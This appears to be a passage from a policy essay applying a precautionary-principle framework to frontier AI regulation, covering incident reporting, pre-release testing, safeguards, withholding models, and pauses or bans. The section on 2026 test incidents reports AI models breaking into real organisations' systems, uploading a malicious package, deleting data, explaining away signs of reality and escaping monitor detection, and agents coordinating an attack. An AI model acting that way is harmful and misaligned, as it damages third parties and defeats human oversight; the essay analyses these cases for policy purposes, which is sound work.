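| The lexical model | Every trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary goods | Tiny differences in the chance of catastrophe can be decisive |
| A rule that ignores small differences but allows trade-offs | Transitivity | A series of acceptable steps can lead to an option worse than the first |
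| A rule with a fixed threshold | Agreement between verdicts on parts and wholes | The planner can't safely assess chemicals one at a time |
| Stewart's two-stage rule, which weighs trade-offs first | Precaution as a condition on every choice | A much more dangerous option can win before caution applies |

Peterson gives up the precautionary principle as a decision rule. In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, he advises doctors to use it to guide their beliefs, but not to choose treatments. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his alternative includes a preference for false positives and a requirement to consider all experts' views. A doctor following this approach would be quicker to believe that a drug is harmful, but would still need another rule to decide whether to prescribe it.

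It is less clear which principle Steel would reject. He accepts that his interpretation implies Peterson's precaution condition, and he rejects exact trade-offs. But Stefánsson's theorem doesn't need exact trade-offs, so Steel has to reject something else. He told Stefánsson that he takes the results to show which standard principles a defender of precaution must reject, but Stefánsson doesn't report which ones he would choose. A threshold seems to fit his approach best, because each version of his principle applies only once the evidence for a threat is strong enough. He would then have to accept that a rule can approve each of several acts individually but reject them together, and he already accepts something similar in his example of antibiotics before surgery.

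None of these theorems applies to Steel's meta-precautionary principle, the requirement to avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. That requirement does not rank acts, so it does not imply Peterson's precaution condition. Cost-benefit analysis based on best estimates satisfies the requirement, even though such analysis freely trades catastrophe against ordinary goods. Stefánsson explicitly sets this reading of the principle aside, and Boyer-Kassem reports that Peterson allows it too. The exemption doesn't cover the versions that Steel builds from a harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy, because those specify what a regulator should choose.

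The meta-precautionary principle can't screen out incoherent rules either. If the government ranked each higher water level strictly better than the last, but still ranked low above full, every level would be worse than some other and the rule would select none of them. This would happen even though the government in the example knows every probability exactly. A regulator who has checked that a lack of evidence won't prevent a rule from selecting an option therefore still has to check that the rule's rankings don't form a cycle.

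## AI measures short of a halt

A version of the precautionary principle for advanced AI needs the same three parts as one for salmon farms: a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. California has already specified a harm in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers the companies that build the most capable AI models. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damages of $1 billion.

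Those figures suit a law that mainly asks companies for information. They would cause trouble in a rule that can delay or withhold a product, because the consistency test applies them to the precaution too. Delaying a model that helps doctors could plausibly harm more than 50 patients, so hardly any strong measure would pass. A higher threshold avoids this:

*If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which developing or using AI systems could kill or seriously injure at least 100,000 people, developers must take precautions that substantially reduce the chance of this.*

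The rule counts casualties from any cause over any length of time, to avoid the loophole in the Iraq example. Someone with a different safety target might choose a different threshold and reach different verdicts. The rule refers to "systems" in the plural because Vredenburgh showed that each system in a series can look safe when the series as a whole does not. Steel's book came out long before the AI measures discussed below, so the verdicts on consistency and efficiency apply his tests but are not his.

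### What the 2026 test incidents show

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. Each time, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

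The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found a free email provider, opened an account with PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

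Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though in most reruns it continued attacking.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

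This evidence meets the knowledge condition above, although Anthropic does not ask whether it would trigger a precautionary rule. An AI agent can reach systems that nobody meant it to touch, explain away signs of real damage and mislead a monitor. A mass-casualty event would also require a target such as a power grid or a hospital network. Nobody has observed that last step, so the evidence shows a plausible mechanism but not a record of similar harm. It ranks as 2 on the scale used for the carbon tax and the invasion of Iraq.

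Deliberate misuse is another mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems will pursue aims of their own against human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination between agents. The models were following instructions to attack something, and they lacked the safeguards that released products have. But the finding about coordination covers only Anthropic's models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI communicated and collaborated before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in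 July.

No one can calculate an incident rate from these cases either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, but only 9.2 million of them showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to do damage. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

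The University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, writing before the incidents, doubted that the evidence about AI was good enough to trigger the precautionary principle, because experts disagree strongly about the dangers and benefits. But a rule that requires only a plausible mechanism can apply despite that disagreement.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

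Steel's meta-precautionary principle rules out postponing the choice between these two mistakes until more is known, though it does not settle that choice. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone regulation of existential risk "to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". Under that rule, regulation would never begin if the knowledge never came.

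Waiting may well not produce the needed knowledge about AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and expects auditing to become harder as models improve. Waiting may therefore leave regulators with worse evidence about more capable systems. McGinnis could fix his proposal by setting a date after which specified safeguards would become compulsory unless developers had met a stated standard of evidence.

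A legislature worried about entrenching bad rules can write laws that expire after a set period, such as two years, unless renewed. But renewal should not depend on proof that the law prevented a disaster, because nobody can prove the disaster would otherwise have happened, and even a useful law would lapse.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since it makes companies produce evidence that can inform later policy. Whether this satisfies Steel's requirement depends on how the evidence is used. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations by November 16 on compulsory independent checks, emergency shutdown and other matters. Without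 a further deadline for acting on those recommendations, California could go on collecting reports indefinitely.

### Reporting incidents and publishing safety plans

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, and it protects employees who report problems. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, and sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

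New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, allows only 72 hours but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Reporting could itself create danger if an attacker obtained an incident report explaining how a model had entered a hospital network. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and requires only brief details, including the nature and date of the incident. With those protections, it is hard to see how reporting could plausibly lead to 100,000 casualties, so the measure passes the consistency test.

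Reporting also costs little, but on its own it resembles the leaflets in the example of the city's water. A company can file every report on time and still release a dangerous model, so reporting alone does not meet the rule's requirement to substantially reduce the chance of disaster. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of governance principles and similarly concludes that the principles call for verified compliance, while the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

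Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends that restraint, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experimentation and gives legislators information they need to write better rules. This is a good argument for gathering evidence through reporting, but it doesn't show that reporting can replace safeguards.

A duty to search test records promptly for unexpected internet access would help more than a shorter reporting deadline. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the law covered such an incident, the 15 days would have started about seven months after it happened. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours would have saved 12 days, whereas a prompt search could have saved most of the seven months.

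California could also warn other developers. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so another company using its services might have had the same fault. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Adding a prompt, anonymous warning to other developers would take very little effort.

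Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by its governor on July 6, 2026, that requires an independent third party to audit AI companies' safety practices. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires this. An audit could reveal that a company never searches its test records, which the company would be unlikely to mention in its own reports.

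### Testing before release

All four incidents happened during the kind of test Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Testers had left the safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and the models then attacked real organisations. Testing this way fails the consistency test because it sets off the same mechanism that justifies testing.

Developers can fix their tests, just as the salmon regulator could fix the drain when the tanks emptied into the spawning river. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if its partner had isolated the test environments from the internet as intended. The company now also has monitors that halt a test when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Tests with both isolation and an automatic stop would pass.

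A rule against faulty configuration would be too narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. A regulator should therefore require tests to be isolated from the internet, or at least closely supervised when they need internet access.

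Testing also delays each new model, say by two months. Some patients might suffer because their doctors got a better model later, but the doctors could still use older models, and a two-month delay is unlikely to cause 100,000 casualties. The delay therefore passes the consistency test and counts only as a drawback.

A failed test is good evidence of danger, stronger than the evidence of safety that a passed test provides. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has now added one and thinks that other gaps in its tests probably remain. A regulator who allowed release only after tests had proved a model safe might never approve one, which would amount to a ban. The regulator could instead specify the tests, set a date for completing them and require monitoring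 after release.

### Safeguards triggered by capabilities

A developer can limit the burden of precaution by committing in advance to specific protections for any model that reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The companies that could not rule out their models helping with biological weapons released those models with additional safeguards.

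Whether a safeguard policy passes the meta-precautionary principle depends on how its trigger is worded. If safeguards apply only when tests *show* that a model helps novices make weapons, an inconclusive test leaves the model without safeguards. That wording fails the principle because it allows uncertainty to block the precaution. A policy that applies safeguards unless tests *rule out* such help passes, because the safeguards still apply after an inconclusive test.

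Safeguards can fail the consistency test if they are too crude. A filter that refused every question about viruses might obstruct vaccine research during an epidemic, which could easily harm more than 100,000 people. Giving verified researchers a less restricted version would avoid this. Filters can also obstruct security work. Anthropic does not use its hacking filters in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of what testers need to do.

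The company replayed three of the incidents to see which safeguards would have worked. The filters for Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, would have blocked all three. Another safeguard, which checks each action before the model takes it, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A regulator who required only that safeguard might therefore have failed to prevent one of the three incidents.

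A model's ability is also a poor guide to how it will behave. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to be much less skilled, so the difference probably lies in what it is willing to do. Anthropic cautions that part of the difference may also come from Mythos 5.1 recognising a simulation. Safeguards should still depend on tests of both behaviour and ability.

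Anthropic's account describes a precaution that the company dropped, a set of training exercises that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure when it met a legitimate barrier. Anthropic trained one version with the exercises and one without. It had little evidence that they worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now regards as a mistake. Laziness would not have counted against the exercises under Steel's consistency test, because a lazy model is not a catastrophe. The company could then have dropped them on grounds of efficiency only if it had another precaution that did the same job with fewer drawbacks.

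### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Suppose this leap put the model about seven months ahead of other developers' models.

Restricting such a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. An engineer who maintains a hospital's software might have used it to find a flaw before a criminal did. Whether the restriction passes the consistency test depends on who lacks access to the model and for how long.

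| Option | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model from everyone indefinitely | They wait for an equivalent model | They get no head start | Fails |
| Give it to selected defenders first | They wait for an equivalent model | Some get a head start | Passes if they use the time to repair flaws |
| Release it to everyone with safeguards | Filters block much of their work | Filters block some of their work | Passes if the safeguards hold |

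Withholding the model from everyone fails because other developers would catch up. A seven-month lead would end in about November 2026, and attackers could then use an equivalent model against flaws that nobody had repaired. The same mechanism justified withholding the model, and the evidence for it is about as good here. Signs of similar ability appeared elsewhere even earlier, on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

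Giving the model to defenders first allows seven months for repairs, but this helps only if the repairs get done. Suppose defenders find 5,000 flaws and report them to the software's maintainers, who fix only 200, or 4%, before attackers catch up. There would then be too few people fixing flaws, and paying maintainers might protect the public more than giving the model to another fifty companies.

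The restriction is easier to justify if the model is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Attackers have to exploit a flaw, while defenders mainly have to find and repair it, so withholding such a model hinders attackers more than defenders.

Steel's efficiency requirement favours the less burdensome of two measures that protect people equally well. Anthropic offered a possible alternative to restricted access on June 9, when it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If those safeguards stop attackers as well as restricted access does, they are the more efficient measure, because ordinary users keep most of the benefits.

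*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking ability. The government later asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

A restriction that lasts only as long as an assessment is much easier to justify than an indefinite one, provided that officials have a deadline for finishing the assessment. Outsiders also need to know the standard being applied. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, according to Hiscott and colleagues. Unless it is published, nobody outside government can check whether officials examine the dangers of withholding a model as carefully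 as the dangers of releasing it.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law because many environmental treaties contain it and states have extended it to public health. They argue that the alarm of leading AI experts meets the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They also cite a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They connect the principle to the right to life because human rights courts can already hear cases about that right.

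Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities that do not support the duty they describe. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle of international law. Trouwborst, who gave the tripod its name, argued in 2007 that in general international law precaution applied only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. The duty is therefore a serious proposal about how courts should develop the law, but it is not yet settled law.

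It is also unclear what the duty requires. Due diligence could mean assessing risks and sharing information about them, which fits the reporting and testing measures above. But the paper also argues that states should not authorise AI products until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects. No developer can currently meet that standard, so it would block every new model.

The article's most effective argument uses Sunstein's own work against critics of AI regulation who rely on him. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he accepts what he calls an *Anti-Catastrophe Principle*. As Druzin and colleagues report it, when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and nobody can assign a probability to it, regulators may keep a large margin of safety and need less evidence that the harm is probable. The principle requires cost-effectiveness but not a cost-benefit analysis, so regulators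 should choose the least costly way to reach a given level of safety but don't have to show that the safety is worth the cost.

Druzin and colleagues conclude that Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI's existential risk. They are right that his paralysis argument does not support leaving such risks alone, since it concerned a rule triggered by any risk at all. But a margin of safety against one catastrophe can reduce the margin against another, as would have happened if Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from every defender. The principle therefore needs something like Steel's consistency test before it can be used to recommend a particular measure.

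### The case against precautionary regulation

McGinnis argues that regulation would delay "extraordinary benefits" that are certain in order to guard against a danger on which there is no consensus. Ethics Unwrapped lists vaccine development and the prediction of protein structures among the things AI has already helped with. The argument is strongest against rules that apply to every model. A compulsory two-month delay would hold back even the models that would never have hurt anyone, and the disaster it guards against might never have happened anyway. The argument is weaker against safeguards triggered by capabilities, because most models and most users never encounter them.

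Different rules in each state add costs without improving safety. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California will require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Their reporting deadlines still differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI out of concern that it discourages development. The efficiency requirement supports the critics on this point, since one reporting standard could provide the same protection at lower cost. SB 53 already allows California to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own.

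Critics also argue that precautionary regulation suits other technologies better. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) compares the European Union's AI Act with the regulation of medicines, where a developer tests a product, obtains approval and then watches for side effects. It argues that risk frameworks designed for older AI systems fit language models poorly, and it prefers rules for specific applications. This is a strong objection. A drug has a stated use and a dose, so a trial can cover most of what patients will do with it. But a general-purpose model may do anything from writing a poem to attacking a server, and no test before release can cover that whole range. Anthropic's failure to anticipate the conditions behind its own incidents supports the critics.

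That is a good reason not to rely on approval before release. It is a weaker reason to regulate only applications, because the four incidents happened during a developer's tests, and rules for AI in hospitals or banks would not have covered them. A later report from the same institute, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to report incidents would cover those that happen during testing.

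## Pausing or banning the most advanced AI

Reporting duties, tests and safeguards allow companies to keep building more capable models. Some scientists, politicians and AI company employees want companies to stop building them, at least for a time. Their proposals range from a few weeks' delay at one company to a permanent worldwide ban, so a side effect serious enough to justify rejecting one proposal may hardly matter for another.

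### Four kinds of stop

A company or country can pause alone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a developer using some of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. (*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all intellectual work.) Companies already lose time to safety failures. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reports that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

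A conditional pause starts when a stated condition is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That condition depends on the company's own opinion. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This is a good objection to a pause that starts only after an accident, like the salmon rule that applied only after escaped fish had damaged a wild stock. It is a weaker objection to a pause that starts on a condition such as a dangerous ability or an inconclusive safety test.

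The most detailed plan for a verified international halt is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Article I bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent its development in countries that have not joined. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the plan's main method as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The plan's conditions for ending the halt include an established consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

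In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

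The best-known proposal falls between a temporary pause and a permanent ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was not a call for a temporary pause like the one in 2023. The proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether the two conditions for lifting the ban had been met.

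A ban's definitions can also have side effects. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On a broad reading, that could include models already on sale, which the new agency would have to destroy. Hospitals and security teams would lose tools they use now, although the bill's sponsors are worried about systems that nobody has built yet.

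### Lives lost by waiting

The version of the precautionary principle used for milder AI measures applies when a plausible mechanism could lead to 100,000 deaths or serious injuries. A long halt fails the consistency test under that version. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a five-year halt delayed treatments that would have prevented one in 3,000 of the deaths in that period, more than 100,000 people would die preventable deaths.

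In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That may be too optimistic, but a regulator who treats disasters from superintelligence as plausible can't dismiss cures from it as fantasy, because both predictions assume similar abilities. A pause of a few months is acceptable for the same reason as a two-month delay for testing. Bostrom himself expects new medicines to reduce death rates slowly, because they must go through long clinical trials.

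People who want a halt usually fear something much worse than 100,000 casualties. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone with this fear could use a second version of the principle, in which the harm is human extinction and the precaution is a halt. The salmon regulator did something similar when she required sterile fish at one threshold and tanks at a more serious one. Delayed cures would not end humanity, because people would go on having children. The halt would therefore no longer fail the consistency test because of delayed cures, though they would still count against it.

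This second version needs its own evidence. Amodei points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would still be far short of extinction. The path from today's incidents to extinction therefore has more unobserved steps than the path to 100,000 casualties. A regulator who accepts that longer path must also accept paths from a halt to extinction that have as many unobserved steps.

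### Bostrom's case for surgery

Bostrom argues that the deaths from waiting deserve much more weight. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, of age and disease. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is not safe either, because the disease will eventually be fatal.

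His simplest model counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly risk of death would be about 0.07% and people could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

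This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

A second model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p* be the chance of disaster today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the current death rate (2.5% a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after success. The best delay is:

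*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays for some illustrative risks:

| Chance of disaster today | Falls by 1% of its value a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
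| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Launching immediately at a 50% risk can make sense if research lowers that risk slowly. If research lowers it by only 1% of its value a year, waiting a year raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, half of whom would have survived the launch, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. If research instead lowers the risk by 10% of its value a year, the first year gains five points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Bostrom's argument therefore does not rule out every long pause. Someone who believes the middle figure in the bottom row should want to wait more than nine years.

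Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is ready to launch, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the dangers of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

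Bostrom's own footnote exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison. He writes that the chance of disaster could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. The simple model would favour this launch, though hardly anyone would accept it. A surgeon also needs the patient's permission, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of billions of people who had never agreed. The October 2025 statement's requirement of public buy-in partly addresses this lack of consent.

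Another objection is that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the forum version of the paper, noting that an overall answer would have to include other important factors. He had originally planned a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

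Leaving out future people can change the answer. A year's pause loses at most 62 million lives, and that many only if success would have saved everyone who dies in that year. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If we also count future people, and assume that 130 million will be born each year for the next thousand years if humanity survives, a reduction of 0.05 points is enough. Bostrom's paper is therefore a strong argument that waiting would lose many lives, but not that existing people's lifespans should decide how long to wait.

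### Defences that never arrive

A halt might also contribute to extinction by delaying protection against other dangers. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could counter new biological weapons and help states avoid war. If humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from dangers that superintelligence would remove, the total risk is about 0.5% over a five-year halt. Under a permanent ban, it reaches about 9.5% over a century and keeps rising after that.

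A permanent ban probably fails the consistency test. The claim that superintelligence could prevent extinction is about as speculative as the claim that it could cause it, so a regulator who accepts one as plausible can hardly exclude the other. A temporary halt is easier to justify because it postpones any protection superintelligence might offer instead of giving it up, and people working on defenses can use existing models in the meantime.

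### Rivals who keep going

The most common political objection to a pause is that less cautious rivals would take the lead. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Losing a commercial advantage does not threaten humanity. But if a rival's carelessly built system could escape control, that danger comes from the same mechanism that justifies the pause, so the consistency test has to include it.

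Only the danger that a pause adds should count against it. Rivals will build their systems whether or not the leader pauses, but a pause can add danger by putting a less careful developer in front or by making the leader rush afterwards to catch up.

Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a three-month American pause would use up less than half of it. If the United States stopped for a year and China continued at its present pace, China would finish the year five months ahead. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that speed, the Americans would need another five or six months to catch up, so China would lead for nearly eleven months in all. A short pause by one country can therefore pass the test, but a year-long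 one fails if the rival is less careful. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so a single company has even less time, and it is unclear which one leads.

Parrack adds that the American lead matters little if China can steal the models, and that companies could use a slower period to improve their security. This supports the case for slowing down, but Parrack is defending lower research spending while companies keep selling AI, not a complete halt.

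Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a short pause in which the United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan limits the danger from rivals as long as the companies resume in time. However, arms treaties often take years to negotiate, and a seven-month lead would not last that long.

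### Clashes over enforcement

An international halt reduces the danger from rivals, but someone has to deal with countries that refuse to join or that cheat. According to the draft treaty's commentary, superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". That claim gives the treaty's parties a strong reason to use any means available. If a government interpreted "reasonable measures" to include bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, the halt could lead to nuclear war.

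The argument for enforcing a treaty with air strikes resembles the argument for invading Iraq, except that the target might be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear war might leave survivors, but the path from an air strike to extinction is no more speculative than the path from today's AI agents to extinction. A treaty that relies on such strikes therefore fails the consistency test. One that limits its parties to inspections, export controls and economic pressure is much more likely to pass.

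Economic pressure can be dangerous too. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. The threat might persuade China to negotiate. But the American oil embargo of 1941 helped cause war with Japan, and a government that expects a treaty to leave it permanently weaker may prefer a confrontation. Offering China terms it could accept would make the treaty safer and easier to sign.

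### Control over the stop

Any halt gives someone the power to decide who may build advanced AI. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, runs the company currently winning the race. Rules that froze every company in its present position could protect that company's lead. Chinese experts quoted by Qi make a similar complaint about countries, arguing that both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

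These are good reasons to distrust a plan's sponsors, but an unfair commercial advantage is not an extinction risk. Bostrom describes two more dangerous possibilities. A national security exemption could move the most advanced work into the military, where there would be less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Enforcing a pause or ban could also require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

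The exemption is the more immediate problem. It would let the most dangerous research continue and direct it towards weapons, so a halt with this exemption would probably fail the test. The path from inspecting data centres to global tyranny is much less direct. International inspectors have monitored nuclear facilities for decades without gaining power over the states they visit. The authority of data-centre inspectors would be easier to accept if it did not come from one side. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends giving the power to restrict dangerous systems to a body with broader legitimacy, in which the United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors.

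### How the verdict depends on the numbers

Even a carefully designed halt may still have some chance of causing extinction. If continuing and halting both fail the consistency test, one fallback is to compare the total chance of catastrophe under each, as the lexical rule does. The halt is better if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk it adds.

The table uses invented figures, in which a halt reduces the chance of AI causing extinction by two-fifths but adds two percentage points of risk through war, careless rivals and delayed defences.

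| Chance of extinction without a halt | AI risk with a halt | Total risk with a halt | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.6% | Continue |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | Neither |
| 10% | 6% | 8% | Halt |
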